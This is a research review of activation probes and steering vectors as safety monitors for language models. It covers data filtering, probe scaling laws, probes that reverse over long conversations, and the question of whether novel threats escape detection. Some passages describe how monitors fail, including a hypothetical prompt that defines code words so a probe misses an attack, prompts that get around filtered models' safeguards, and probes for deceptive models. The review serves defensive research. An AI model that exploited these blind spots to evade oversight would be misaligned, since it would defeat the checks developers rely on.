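The models trained with the placeholder refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary instructions notably more often. The models given medical tokens as input but not trained on them refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Removing whole documents worked badly, because the resulting model refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions.

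A model doesn't need to know a subject to learn to refuse questions about it. Ignorance may even help if the developer is happy to block the whole subject. It is less clear why the document filter did so poorly. It may have left many scattered medical sentences in the training data, which would make familiar and unfamiliar text harder to tell apart.

The limits are the same as for the probes. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several missing subjects at once. If a model should discuss vaccines but not weapons, and both are unfamiliar to it, unfamiliarity can't be used to tell them apart.

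### Facts and tendencies

These results seem to conflict with the experiment in which Li and colleagues added toxic posts to a model's training data and found that the model was easier to steer away from toxicity. If adding bad data can make a model safer, removing it should make the model less safe.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of experiment removed different things. Precise knowledge, such as a laboratory method, comes from a small number of documents, and a model that never reads them can't work it out. A propensity, such as being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request, needs no precise knowledge, since a model can be rude with words it learned anywhere. Filtering should therefore work well against precise knowledge but poorly against propensities, and a model may need to have seen a bad propensity to learn to avoid it.

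The evidence fits this reasonably well. The evidence on knowledge comes from the biology models and Rathi and Radford's medical models. For tendencies, O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove harmful content. The filtered models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones, and prompts full of bad examples still got around their safeguards.

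O'Brien and colleagues offer the distinction between facts and tendencies only as speculation. It rests on comparing studies that differ in almost everything, including their models, filters, attacks and measures. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge will miss answers on a biology exam, but it can be scored as toxic for almost any insult. A proper test would train two models on the same data, with a body of facts removed for one and examples of a tendency removed for the other, and then attack both in the same way.

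Filtering also does something to tendencies, since Li and colleagues' clean model was less toxic than the others as long as nobody steered them.

Another explanation for the difference, from Rathi and Radford, is that some subjects are easier to recognise than others. Medical text contains words that a filtered model has hardly trained on. Toxic text mostly combines ordinary words in nasty ways, so unfamiliarity doesn't help identify it. The two explanations are compatible, but they make different predictions about a harm such as fraud. Fraud needs few rare facts and uses everyday language, so a filter would probably neither prevent it nor make it easier to recognise.

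### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking fits neither category well, because it depends partly on knowledge of particular flaws and partly on general coding skill. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to remove this ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model's weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody was training it to hack. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

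Moonshot then ran its own test on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model was given the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by an attacker.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
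| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The 90.5% and 81% scores belong to separate versions of the model, although people often describe them as a fall from one to the other. Removing the security data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model, which lacks that data, still scores 47.7 points above its predecessor, compared with 57.2 points for the other version, so about five sixths of the improvement remained.

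There are two plausible reasons, and we can't separate them using the scores. One is that the model presumably kept whatever K3 already knew about security, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of K3. The biology and medical models, by contrast, never trained on most of the removed material. The other reason is that finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as fixing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills.

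Removing a category of harm from the training data doesn't make it safe to stop monitoring for it. A developer who assumed the released model knew nothing about hacking would be badly wrong. The test measured exploits rather than activations, so it doesn't show whether removing the data made a probe for cyberattacks more or less accurate.

### Knowledge that arrives after training

A model can also use facts it never learned if they are in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models lacked the facts but did well when given the abstract.

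Circuit breaking prevented this, because it disrupts the model's processing of such text wherever the text comes from. Models with both protections held up better than models with either one alone. But no model withstood an attacker who first trained it on dangerous biology and then supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for a single abstract, but less so for an agent that searches hundreds of papers and combines them, a case the test didn't cover.

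Further training is a slower way to restore missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models on medical text until the models predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. They did the same with a model that had undergone unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. To catch up at 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed one thirteenth as much text as the placeholder model and two thirds as much as the model trained without medical documents. Filtering out documents was therefore only a little harder to undo than unlearning.

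Whether a probe still works after further training depends on who does the training. Someone who downloads a model and trains it on biology won't be running the developer's probe. A company that lets customers adapt a model on its own servers can retrain the probe afterwards if it has labelled examples of the new harm. Material in the prompt is harder to handle because the model takes it in during a conversation, which leaves no time for retraining.

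### Activations that reorganise around the prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), show that a prompt can change how a model arranges familiar words. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid, then gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of the words along a random walk across it. The model had to continue the list with a word adjacent to the last one on the grid. It could not have learned this grid from its training data.

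To see whether the activations came to match the grid, Park and colleagues averaged the recent activations for each word and calculated

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 .$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. $E$ is small when neighbours have similar activations. $E$ fell as the list got longer. Shortly after it reached its lowest value, the model's predictions improved quickly. When the researchers plotted the activations along their two main directions of variation, the words formed a grid.

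In a similar test, the prompt placed words around a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The model's representations of the two words were close together in an early layer, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides in a late layer, as in the prompt.

The result was different for words that already had a strong arrangement. Engels and colleagues had found that models represent the days of the week in a circle. When Park and colleagues shuffled the days, the old circle remained in the two main directions, and the new one appeared in the next two. The model still learned to follow the new order.

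Park and colleagues did not test probes, so the implications for oversight are an inference. A probe trained on ordinary text measures the directions that mattered in that text. If the new meaning of a word appears along other directions, as it did for the days, the probe will keep detecting the old meaning. Suppose a user spends a long prompt defining harmless words as code for the steps of an attack. The model might learn the code and answer in it, while the probe detects only fruit and sand. But decoding the words may also activate the dangerous concept, and the probe would then fire as usual. The grid and ring experiments can't settle this, because they give words no new meaning for which the model already has a direction.

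### Probes that reverse during a conversation

A prompt can also change how a model represents a concept it already knows. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell true answers from false ones. They used yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through a vacuum?" They then placed a conversation before the question and applied the same probe.

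If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, with $a^+$ the true answer and $a^-$ the false one, the separation between them is

$$\sum_q \big[\phi(q,a^+) - \phi(q,a^-)\big].$$

A positive sum means that the probe favours true answers overall, and a negative sum means that it favours false ones.

In the simplest test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave a few reversed answers. The sum turned negative, and a probe for ethical answers also reversed. These probes may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. So Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data for a new probe, to force it to track truth in both settings.

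The new probe still failed on longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious, and in another it described the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probe came to favour false answers to questions about the conversation's topic, but stayed roughly correct on general science questions. Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but the researchers presented them as if it had. The effect was similar when Gemma itself held the conversation about consciousness. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

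The probe fails only on the topic under discussion, which is where the developer needs it. A developer who checks the probe during a long conversation by asking a few standard questions would therefore find nothing wrong. Steering is also affected. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same steering vector can have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

This is a familiar concept changing its position rather than a new one forming. A model's representation of truth may also be less stable than its representation of harm. Playing a role can lead a model to treat the role's claims as true, but a recipe for poison is dangerous whoever is speaking. It would be easy to repeat the experiment with a probe for harmful requests.

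### Concepts that people lack

Conversely, a model can have a concept for which people have no word. A developer then can't write a label for the concept, even if it would be easy to read from the activations.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could fool the camera, so to find out whether the diamond is really there, the owners train a second program, the reporter, to answer questions using the AI's internal state. The owners check the reporter's answers in cases where they know the truth.

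A reporter would pass if it translated what the AI knows about the diamond, but also if it worked out what a person watching the camera would believe. These two kinds of reporter agree whenever people can tell what happened and differ only when the camera misleads them. The first kind is especially hard to find if the AI models the room without the concept of a diamond. The problem of matching the AI's concepts to human ones is called ontology identification.

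People provide the labels used to train a linear probe. If a model represented an innocent-looking request as dangerous but the labellers did not see the danger, they would label it harmless, and training would push the probe to reproduce their mistake. The probe can only compute a weighted sum of the model's activations, which rules out some complicated ways of reproducing the labellers' judgments. But "looks dangerous to a person" may well have its own direction in those activations, and the probe could learn that direction instead.

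*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) found such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers looked for directions in its activations that separated the line of play it chose from worse lines its search had explored. The program's own choices supplied the two groups, so no one had to label examples. The researchers kept directions that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and that another network could learn from examples. They gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four solved more such positions after studying AlphaZero's moves.

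The study had only four players, too few to show how much of their gain came from practice. But it does show that a concept without a name can still have a usable direction, and that experts can learn from it. Harm is harder to study this way than chess. AlphaZero's preferred moves are usually good, so they make reliable labels, but researchers have no comparable way to tell which of a language model's unnamed concepts are dangerous.

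Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should invent words for such concepts. Their method adds a new word to a language model and trains only the vector for that word. Users can then put the word in a prompt like any other. The paper presents one word that controls the length of an answer and another that makes answers more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these examples show that a new word can give control over a model, but not yet that people can learn a concept they lacked from one.

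## How model size and the number of labels change the limits

Larger models are generally easier to probe. More labelled examples also reduce a probe's error, but only to a minimum that depends on the model. Researchers have measured both effects closely enough on six familiar tasks to predict roughly how well a probe will work on a larger model. A handful of examples can be enough for an easy concept such as spam, while finer distinctions can take thousands. Steering does not improve consistently with model size, and in two model families it worked less well on larger models.

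### Six datasets of matched pairs

A probe's weights fit only one model, so a company that releases a new model must retrain its probes. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) asked whether developers can predict the result from the model's size and the number of labels.

Most public safety datasets were too easy. On 7 of 14, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.90 with only 32 labelled examples. A classifier that only counted words scored between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14. Wu and Wei therefore built six harder datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of examples that differ only in the part of the text that decides the label.

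| Dataset | What the probe must detect | What differs within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A false statement | The answer, such as which military branch someone served in |
| Sycophancy | The assistant agreeing with a false claim | The user's claim; the assistant agrees in both |
| Policy violation | A text that breaks a given rule | The rule; the text stays the same |
| General harm | A harmful request | A few words, such as "twenty pound notes" or "stage money notes" |
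| Jailbreak | A harmful request inside text that pushes the model to comply | The request |
| Prompt injection | A harmful request inside data that an agent reads, such as an email | The request |

Each dataset has at least a million training examples and another 36,000 for testing. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3), with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model's probes with ten different amounts of data, from 32 labels to a million.

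They compared an ordinary linear probe, which reads a single layer at the last token, with the probe from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which reads every layer and scores every token.

### How the error falls with model size

Wu and Wei report probe error, $E = 1-\mathrm{AUROC}$, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect probe. With a million labels, the error falls with model size along the curve

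$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, $A$ is the error at one billion parameters, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the error falls. For true and false statements in Qwen2.5, the all-layer probe gives $A = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.22$. The measured error was 0.18 in the smallest model and 0.056 in the largest.

The error falls slowly as models grow. Doubling the size of the model multiplies the error by $2^{-0.22}$, or 0.86, so halving the error takes a model $2^{1/0.22}$, or about 23, times larger. If the scores for true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an error of 0.056 catches only about 20% of false statements with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of true ones.

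Other families follow the same kind of curve, but their error falls at different rates. Doubling the size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral-3. Some of this difference may be noise, because the three Ministral-3 models differ in size by less than a factor of four. When Wu and Wei fitted the curve to only three neighbouring Qwen2.5 models at a time, $\alpha$ ranged from 0.10 to 0.28.

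Long extrapolations are almost meaningless because the curves differ so much between model families. Reaching an error of 0.01 on truth would take more than 200 trillion parameters according to the Qwen2.5 curve, but about 600 billion according to the Qwen3.5 curve.

Size is also partly a proxy for how much a model has learned. In OLMo-3-7B, the last-token probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the main stage and 0.111 in the released model, while the number of parameters stayed the same. Qwen1.5, an older family, had higher errors than every newer family at similar sizes.

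### How many labels a probe needs

With fewer labels, the error lies somewhere between guessing and the floor $E(N)$. Wu and Wei's second law describes how it falls as the number of labels $D$ grows:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}} .$$

The bracket is the distance from guessing to the floor, and the fraction is the share of that distance still left. The fraction is 1 with no labels and falls to one half at $D = B/\sqrt{N}$. The constant $B$ therefore measures how many labels a task needs, and for truth in Qwen2.5 it is about 3,400. The law gives these errors:

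| Parameters | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 7 billion | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 72 billion | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

With 100 labels, the probe is close to guessing in the smaller models and poor even in the largest. With 10,000, it is near its error floor in the largest model. Because of the square root in the law, a model 100 times larger needs a tenth as many labels to cover the same share of the distance from guessing to its error floor. Larger models may also need fewer mentions in their training text, since OLMo-7B formed linear relations after fewer joint appearances than OLMo-1B.

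The law misses some large irregularities. Its predictions for truth in Qwen2.5 are typically off by 0.03 and at worst by 0.115. The 3-billion-parameter model needed 3,100 labels to bring the error down to 0.20, while the 7-billion-parameter model needed 6,200, so a larger model is not always the better choice for a given set of labels.

The figures in the table are for the all-layer probe, which is a bad choice when labels are scarce. In the 72-billion-parameter model, it has 655,360 weights, compared with 8,192 for the last-token probe. With 32 labels on that model, the last-token probe's AUROC was up to 0.28 higher. The all-layer probe began to outperform the last-token probe at 10,000 labels in the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 in the four smaller ones. With a million labels, its AUROC was 0.08 higher in the smallest model and less than 0.005 higher in the two largest.

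The last-token probe's error also falls more gradually as the number of labels grows. Wu and Wei describe this by raising both $B$ and $D\sqrt{N}$ to a power $g$, which is about 0.61 for truth in Qwen2.5. The two laws together predicted that the two probes' error curves would cross at 9,300 labels in the 32-billion-parameter model, and the measured curves crossed at 9,100.

### Where the remaining error comes from

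The floor may exist because a linear probe can't read what the model has encoded. Wu and Wei tested this by replacing the last-token probe with a small neural network on the same layer. Across 13 models with a million labels each, this changed the AUROC by at most 0.004 on average, and for the worse. A nonlinear encoding in that layer is therefore unlikely to explain the floor, unless such a network can't learn to read it.

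Missing knowledge may better explain the errors on the truth task. The statements come from a large database of facts, and Wu and Wei deliberately included obscure subjects. No probe can tell whether an actor served in the army or the marines if the model never learned this. The sycophancy dataset uses only the facts from this set that a very small Qwen model judged correctly. On that dataset, the largest Qwen2.5 model reached an error of 0.05 with 2,200 labels, but on the full set of facts it did not reach that error with a million.

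The comparison is imperfect because the two datasets also present the facts in different formats, and a model can sometimes pass the filter by guessing. But it is consistent with the idea that larger models have lower floors partly because they know more.

The table below shows how much the six tasks differ in Qwen2.5 with the all-layer probe. A dash means a million labels were not enough.

| Task | Effect of doubling model size on the floor | $B$ | Labels for an error of 0.10, 3 billion parameters | Labels for an error of 0.10, 72 billion parameters |
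|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | × 0.75 | 112 | 1,400 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | × 0.75 | 1,326 | 2,800 | 780 |
| Prompt injection | × 0.88 | 111 | 15,000 | 1,300 |
| Truth | × 0.86 | 3,427 | – | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | × 0.87 | 2,135 | – | 20,000 |
| Policy violation | × 0.89 | 2,388 | 410,000 | 88,000 |

Plain harmful requests are the easiest to detect. In the largest model, detecting nearly the same requests inside a jailbreak takes over 150 times as many labels. One in five of the jailbreak examples also hides the request in a code, such as swapped letters. The probe reads only about the first 512 tokens of an example, and some jailbreak wrappers run to 4,000 characters, so it may have missed parts of some requests.

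Wording may also partly explain the low error on plain requests. Claude wrote the pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and some words appeared more often in one kind than the other. Even after a round of corrections, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless one by about 7,400. That is a small share of the roughly 520,000 pairs, but a probe trained on a million labels could learn many such patterns.

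Policy violations are hard for a probe to detect because it has to compare a text with a rule. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, the user's name matters only in relation to the account. The labels also come from a mix of human votes, listed categories and language models, so some of the remaining error probably reflects disagreement about the right answer.

### New models and new harms

The laws are useful for planning a probe on a larger model in a known family. After fitting the first law to at least three small models, Wu and Wei predicted the next model's error with a full set of labels to within 0.02 in 72% of cases and to within 0.05 in 97%. A miss of 0.02 is substantial when the error is 0.06. The median relative miss was 19%, compared with 26% for assuming that the next model would have the same error as the last one.

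The law's advantage over assuming no change grew when predicting across larger gaps in model size. Using Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters, the law's predictions for the two largest models were within 0.02 of the actual values in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for assuming no change.

Wu and Wei also used the laws to choose between collecting more labels and moving to a larger model. For truth in Qwen2.5, they predicted that reaching an error of 0.13 would take 14,900 labels at 7 billion parameters or 7,230 at 14 billion. If the resources needed are measured as parameters multiplied by labels, the larger model needs slightly less. Choosing by the laws gave the option that needed less in 33 of 45 clear cases, compared with 26 for a simple rule of switching models once the learning curve flattens. For a rare harm, though, this measure leaves out what is usually the main expense,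 finding examples and having experts label them.

None of this shows that a probe works on a new harm. For truth and sycophancy, the test statements concern kinds of fact that were absent from the probe's training data, which is a modest form of transfer. For the other four tasks, the test examples are new pairs or texts from the same sources as the training data. Wu and Wei's appendices contain no experiment that tests a probe on a task it wasn't trained for, or that leaves a whole category of harm out of its training data.

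The laws can't fill that gap, because their constants differ from task to task. $B$ alone varies 31-fold across the six tasks. To find the constants for a new harm, a developer would have to collect labelled examples of it and train probes on several models. A developer with ten examples can infer from the laws that more examples would probably help, but can't predict how well the probe will eventually work.

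The fits also describe models before developers have trained them to follow instructions, so the estimates are probably too pessimistic. In the seven Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba trained to follow instructions, the error of the last-token probe on truth was 13% to 40% lower than in the original models.

### Ten positive examples or fewer

A developer worried about a rare behaviour has few examples of it but plenty of ordinary text. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples and got useful results. One task was to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The other was to recognise dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, where the model had answered a neutral question correctly and then answered falsely under pressure from the user.

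With 1 to 10 positive examples, adding negative examples to a balanced training set (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared.

A simple calculation accounts for this pattern. Suppose activations vary independently in $p$ directions with a standard deviation of 1, and the concept moves the average by $\delta$. A difference of means computed from $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives contains the true direction plus sampling noise. It separates new examples by about

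$$d' = \frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + p\,(1/n_+ + 1/n_-)}}$$

standard deviations. Take 1,000 directions and an easy concept with $\delta = 6$. Five positives and five negatives give an AUROC of 0.89. Raising the negatives to 1,750 removes half of the noise, and the AUROC rises to 0.95. With 100 of each, the AUROC is already above 0.999, so extra negatives have nothing left to improve.

For a harder concept with $\delta = 2$, five positives and 1,750 negatives give an AUROC of only 0.58. A thousand examples of each class give 0.88, and unlimited data would give 0.92.

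This is the main reason why Tyagi and Heimersheim can be optimistic while Wu and Wei's probes need thousands of labels. Spam differs from ordinary email in subject, vocabulary and tone, so their activations lie far apart. A minimal pair is designed to remove most of those differences. Tyagi and Heimersheim also kept only examples that the model itself answered correctly, which excludes the cases a probe is least likely to get right. Because the examples differ in these ways, both results can be true of the same model.

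Model size has a similar effect in both studies. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples to detect spam, though not at every increase in size. The formula predicts this trend if the classes lie further apart in larger models.

The gain from extra negatives did not clearly carry over to new material. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the email probes to text-message spam, extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives, but the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 3 percentage points. They also warn that spam is a simple concept, so detecting it well doesn't guarantee success on new and complex kinds of misbehaviour.

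### Making more examples

Developers can also ask a language model to write more positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between 1 and 10 real spam emails and had it write similar ones. Adding one synthetic email for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. It raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026 and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 10 percentage points.

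Using GPT-4o-mini to expand the training set to 10 or 20 times its original size made the probes worse, especially when the original set had very few real emails. The probes seem to have learned GPT-4o-mini's style, and some of the generated emails were nearly identical. Probes that compared activations with the average of each class worsened most, but those built on sparse autoencoder entries kept improving even at 20 times the original size.

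Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, used steering to generate training examples. They steered OLMo-2-7B towards hallucination, sycophancy, toxicity or answers that contradict a given document, then fine-tuned a separate classifier on its answers in place of the real bad examples. On three of the four concepts, the best steering setting produced a better classifier than prompting did. That comparison is biased towards steering, because it sets the best of 28 steering attempts per concept against a single prompting attempt. Steering beat prompting in 29 of the 112 attempts overall, and in none of the attempts on toxicity.

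Stronger steering generally produced the target behaviour more often but made the answers less coherent and more alike. The most useful training data therefore came from settings that balanced the frequency of the behaviour with coherence and variety. This is close to Tyagi and Heimersheim's finding that a little synthetic data helps but a lot is harmful.

Both methods require a model that can produce varied examples of the behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that a model may struggle to do so when the concept is at the edge of its abilities. Synthetic examples are likely to be poorest for harms that the model barely represents, where real examples are also hardest to find.

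### When the labels depend on the model

In Wu and Wei's experiments, every model gets the same examples with the same labels. Other studies let each model generate its own, which makes comparisons between sizes harder to interpret.

*Caught in the Act* (2025) reports that linear probes detect deceptive arguments more accurately in larger models. But the larger models were also better at deceiving. A classifier judged 66.5% of the arguments from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to be deceptive, compared with 79.2% for one with 14 billion. Part of the improvement in detection could therefore come from clearer examples of deception.

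The same study repeatedly removed the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell quickly in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, but larger models had tens to hundreds of directions related to deception. This redundancy helps detection, but it suggests that removing one direction from a large model may leave much of the information in place.

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a signal that a model is about to recall a fact correctly. They gave models prompts about football players, films, cities and songs, such as the start of a sentence naming a film's director. They counted a fact as known if the right answer's tokens were mostly among the model's 500 most likely, and as forgotten if they were mostly in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary. They then tested whether a linear probe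 could distinguish known facts from forgotten ones before the model answered.

| Pythia model | AUROC | Accuracy | Accuracy of the baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.55 | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.84 | 83.1% | 80.3% | 2.8 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.86 | 82.7% | 74.6% | 8.1 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 79.4% | 67.4% | 12.0 |

The gain in the last column grows with every step in size because the baseline gets worse as the numbers of known and forgotten facts become more equal. The probe's accuracy hardly changes, and in the largest model it falls. Tamoyan and colleagues take the growing gain as a sign that larger models develop more robust representations. But the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the balance between known and forgotten facts, shows almost no signal at 70 million parameters and levels off from 1.4 billion. This fits the paper's overall conclusion that a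 model must reach some minimum size, but that the signal doesn't then grow in proportion to size.

The signal also appeared early in training. Probes on saved versions of the 1.4-billion-parameter model were no better than the baseline before training began, but their accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off.

The plateau doesn't contradict the steady decline in error that Wu and Wei found. Each Pythia model has its own set of known and forgotten facts, so the test for a larger model is different and possibly harder. But the plateau is a reason not to assume that every concept becomes steadily easier to read as models grow. Some concepts may appear once a model is large enough and then become only a little easier to read.

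### Steering larger models

Steering has no counterpart to Wu and Wei's laws. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, measured how much a difference-of-means vector could change the refusals of three models. They tried every layer and fitted the largest effect $y$ to the number of parameters $x$, apparently in billions:

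$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}.$$

This gives about 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. Nearly all of the decline is between the two smaller models. The fit has three adjustable constants and only three models, so it can't test whether the decline has this shape.

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models do more computation after the steered layer, which drowns out the added vector. Pushing the models away from refusal worked better than pushing them towards it at every size, probably because these chat models already refused most harmful requests and had little room to refuse more. That limited room may be a simpler explanation for part of the weakness. *What Can We Actually Steer?* describes similar asymmetries in other work, along with a finding that larger models are not necessarily more steerable.

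Deshpande and colleagues compared model sizes on more behaviours. They steered OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters towards their four concepts, using four ways of making vectors, and scored the answers on success, coherence and variety together. The smaller model did significantly better in 8 of the 16 combinations of concept and method, the larger one did significantly better in 2, and the other 6 were inconclusive. They tested both models at the same ten steering strengths, so the smaller one could have done better partly because that range happened to suit it.

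Billa counted more steerable concepts in the larger Pythia models, which seems to conflict with the results of Ali and colleagues. But Billa's count covers concepts whose words were readable at some layer, while Ali and colleagues measured how far a vector moves one behaviour. A larger model could represent more concepts in a readable form and still respond less to steering along any one of them, particularly if it stores the same information along many directions.

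The evidence covers too few model families to say that steering generally weakens with size. But it does show that developers can't assume a steering vector will work better in a larger model just because a probe does.

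## Whether the gaps matter most for novel threats

Researchers have measured failures of probes and steering vectors mostly on familiar material, such as requests about malware that could come from a criminal or a security team. Novel threats seem like the worst case for these methods, because a new harm tends to have few mentions in the training text and few labelled examples. But a model that can't represent a harm usually can't help with it either, which removes part of the danger.

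### Three kinds of novelty

A harm is new to the model if its training text hardly covered it, such as a toxin that chemists described after the developer collected the data. The model then probably encodes the concept weakly or not at all. If a user pastes a paper about the toxin into the prompt, the model may represent the toxin for the length of the conversation, possibly along directions that probes trained earlier don't read.

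A harm is new to overseers if the model contains or derives information about it that they lack. The model may encode the harm well, even along a single direction, but getting labeled examples is a problem. Nobody can collect examples of a harm that nobody has thought of, and people who come across one may label it harmless.

A threat can also combine familiar parts in a new way, as when a scam uses voice cloning to get through a bank's usual password-reset procedure. The model probably has directions for both parts. A linear probe can sum their contributions if each part adds to the danger, but if the danger depends on how the parts relate, the model may encode the combination nonlinearly, in which case a linear probe will miss it.

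Overseers met a clear case of something new to them in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) reported in a joint statement with OpenAI that tests of unreleased models at the two companies had independently turned up weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because these flaws are mathematical, they were there all along, and only the knowledge of them is new. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote US agencies as saying the discoveries don't present an "immediate and widespread threat".

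Before the discovery, developers couldn't label requests that exploit these particular weaknesses. They could have labelled the broader category of attacks on cryptography, and both companies are now adding safeguards against helping with new attacks of that kind. But the companies are withholding their methods, so other developers still can't write examples of the specific weaknesses.

The statement doesn't show how the models encode the finding or whether a probe for cyberattacks would have fired. A model might represent the finding as a direction in its activations, or it might have reached the result through a long series of written steps without storing any of it in its weights.

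### Why novel threats could be the worst case

A model probably represents a rare harm with a weak direction, because linear structure tends to increase as the model sees a concept more often in training. The developer also has few examples for finding that direction. A probe for a known harm may not transfer to a novel one, or it may need a new threshold that the developer has no examples to set.

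These problems make one another worse. The formula given earlier for a difference-of-means probe shows how. Take activations that vary in 1,000 directions and 1,750 harmless examples. Suppose a well-encoded harm moves the average activation by 6 standard deviations and a weakly encoded one by 2, and set the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts exceed it. The probe then catches these shares of harmful prompts:

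| | 100 harmful examples | 5 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Well encoded | 99.8% | 51% |
| Weakly encoded | 10% | 2% |

Having few examples cuts detection roughly in half for the well-encoded harm but to a fifth for the weakly encoded one.

It is hard to predict how well a probe will work on new datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports AUROCs above 0.99 for probes in four models when the training and test examples came from the same datasets, but only 0.83 to 0.92 on datasets left out of training. On the same set of attacks on AI agents, probes caught 98.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and none in Qwen-3.5-2B. Seven standard methods for improving transfer raised average accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

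However, a new threat doesn't always have all of these problems. The cryptographic weaknesses had no labels, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about cryptography. A new scam may resemble old ones closely enough for a fraud probe to detect it. The problems are most likely to occur together when a harm is new to both the model and its overseers, but then the model may be of little use to an attacker.

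### The competence argument

To give real help with a harm, a model has to represent the means, such as which materials to use and in what order. If it can't represent them, it can hardly assist. The damage a developer should expect from a type of request is roughly

$$P(\text{help}) \times P(\text{miss} \mid \text{help}) \times \text{damage per case},$$

where "help" means that the model gives useful assistance and "miss" means that the monitor fails to catch it. The worst-case argument is about the second factor. The competence argument replies that when a concept is absent, the first factor is close to zero, so it hardly matters that a probe would miss it.

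The experiments on filtered models fit this. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models lacked the removed facts unless the prompt supplied them. When it did, the facts were also in the model's activations, where a suitable probe might have found them.

The competence argument is weaker when the model has the knowledge in a form that the tools can't use, as OLMo-7B seems to for stars and their constellations. It therefore covers concepts the model lacks, but not those it encodes nonlinearly or weakly.

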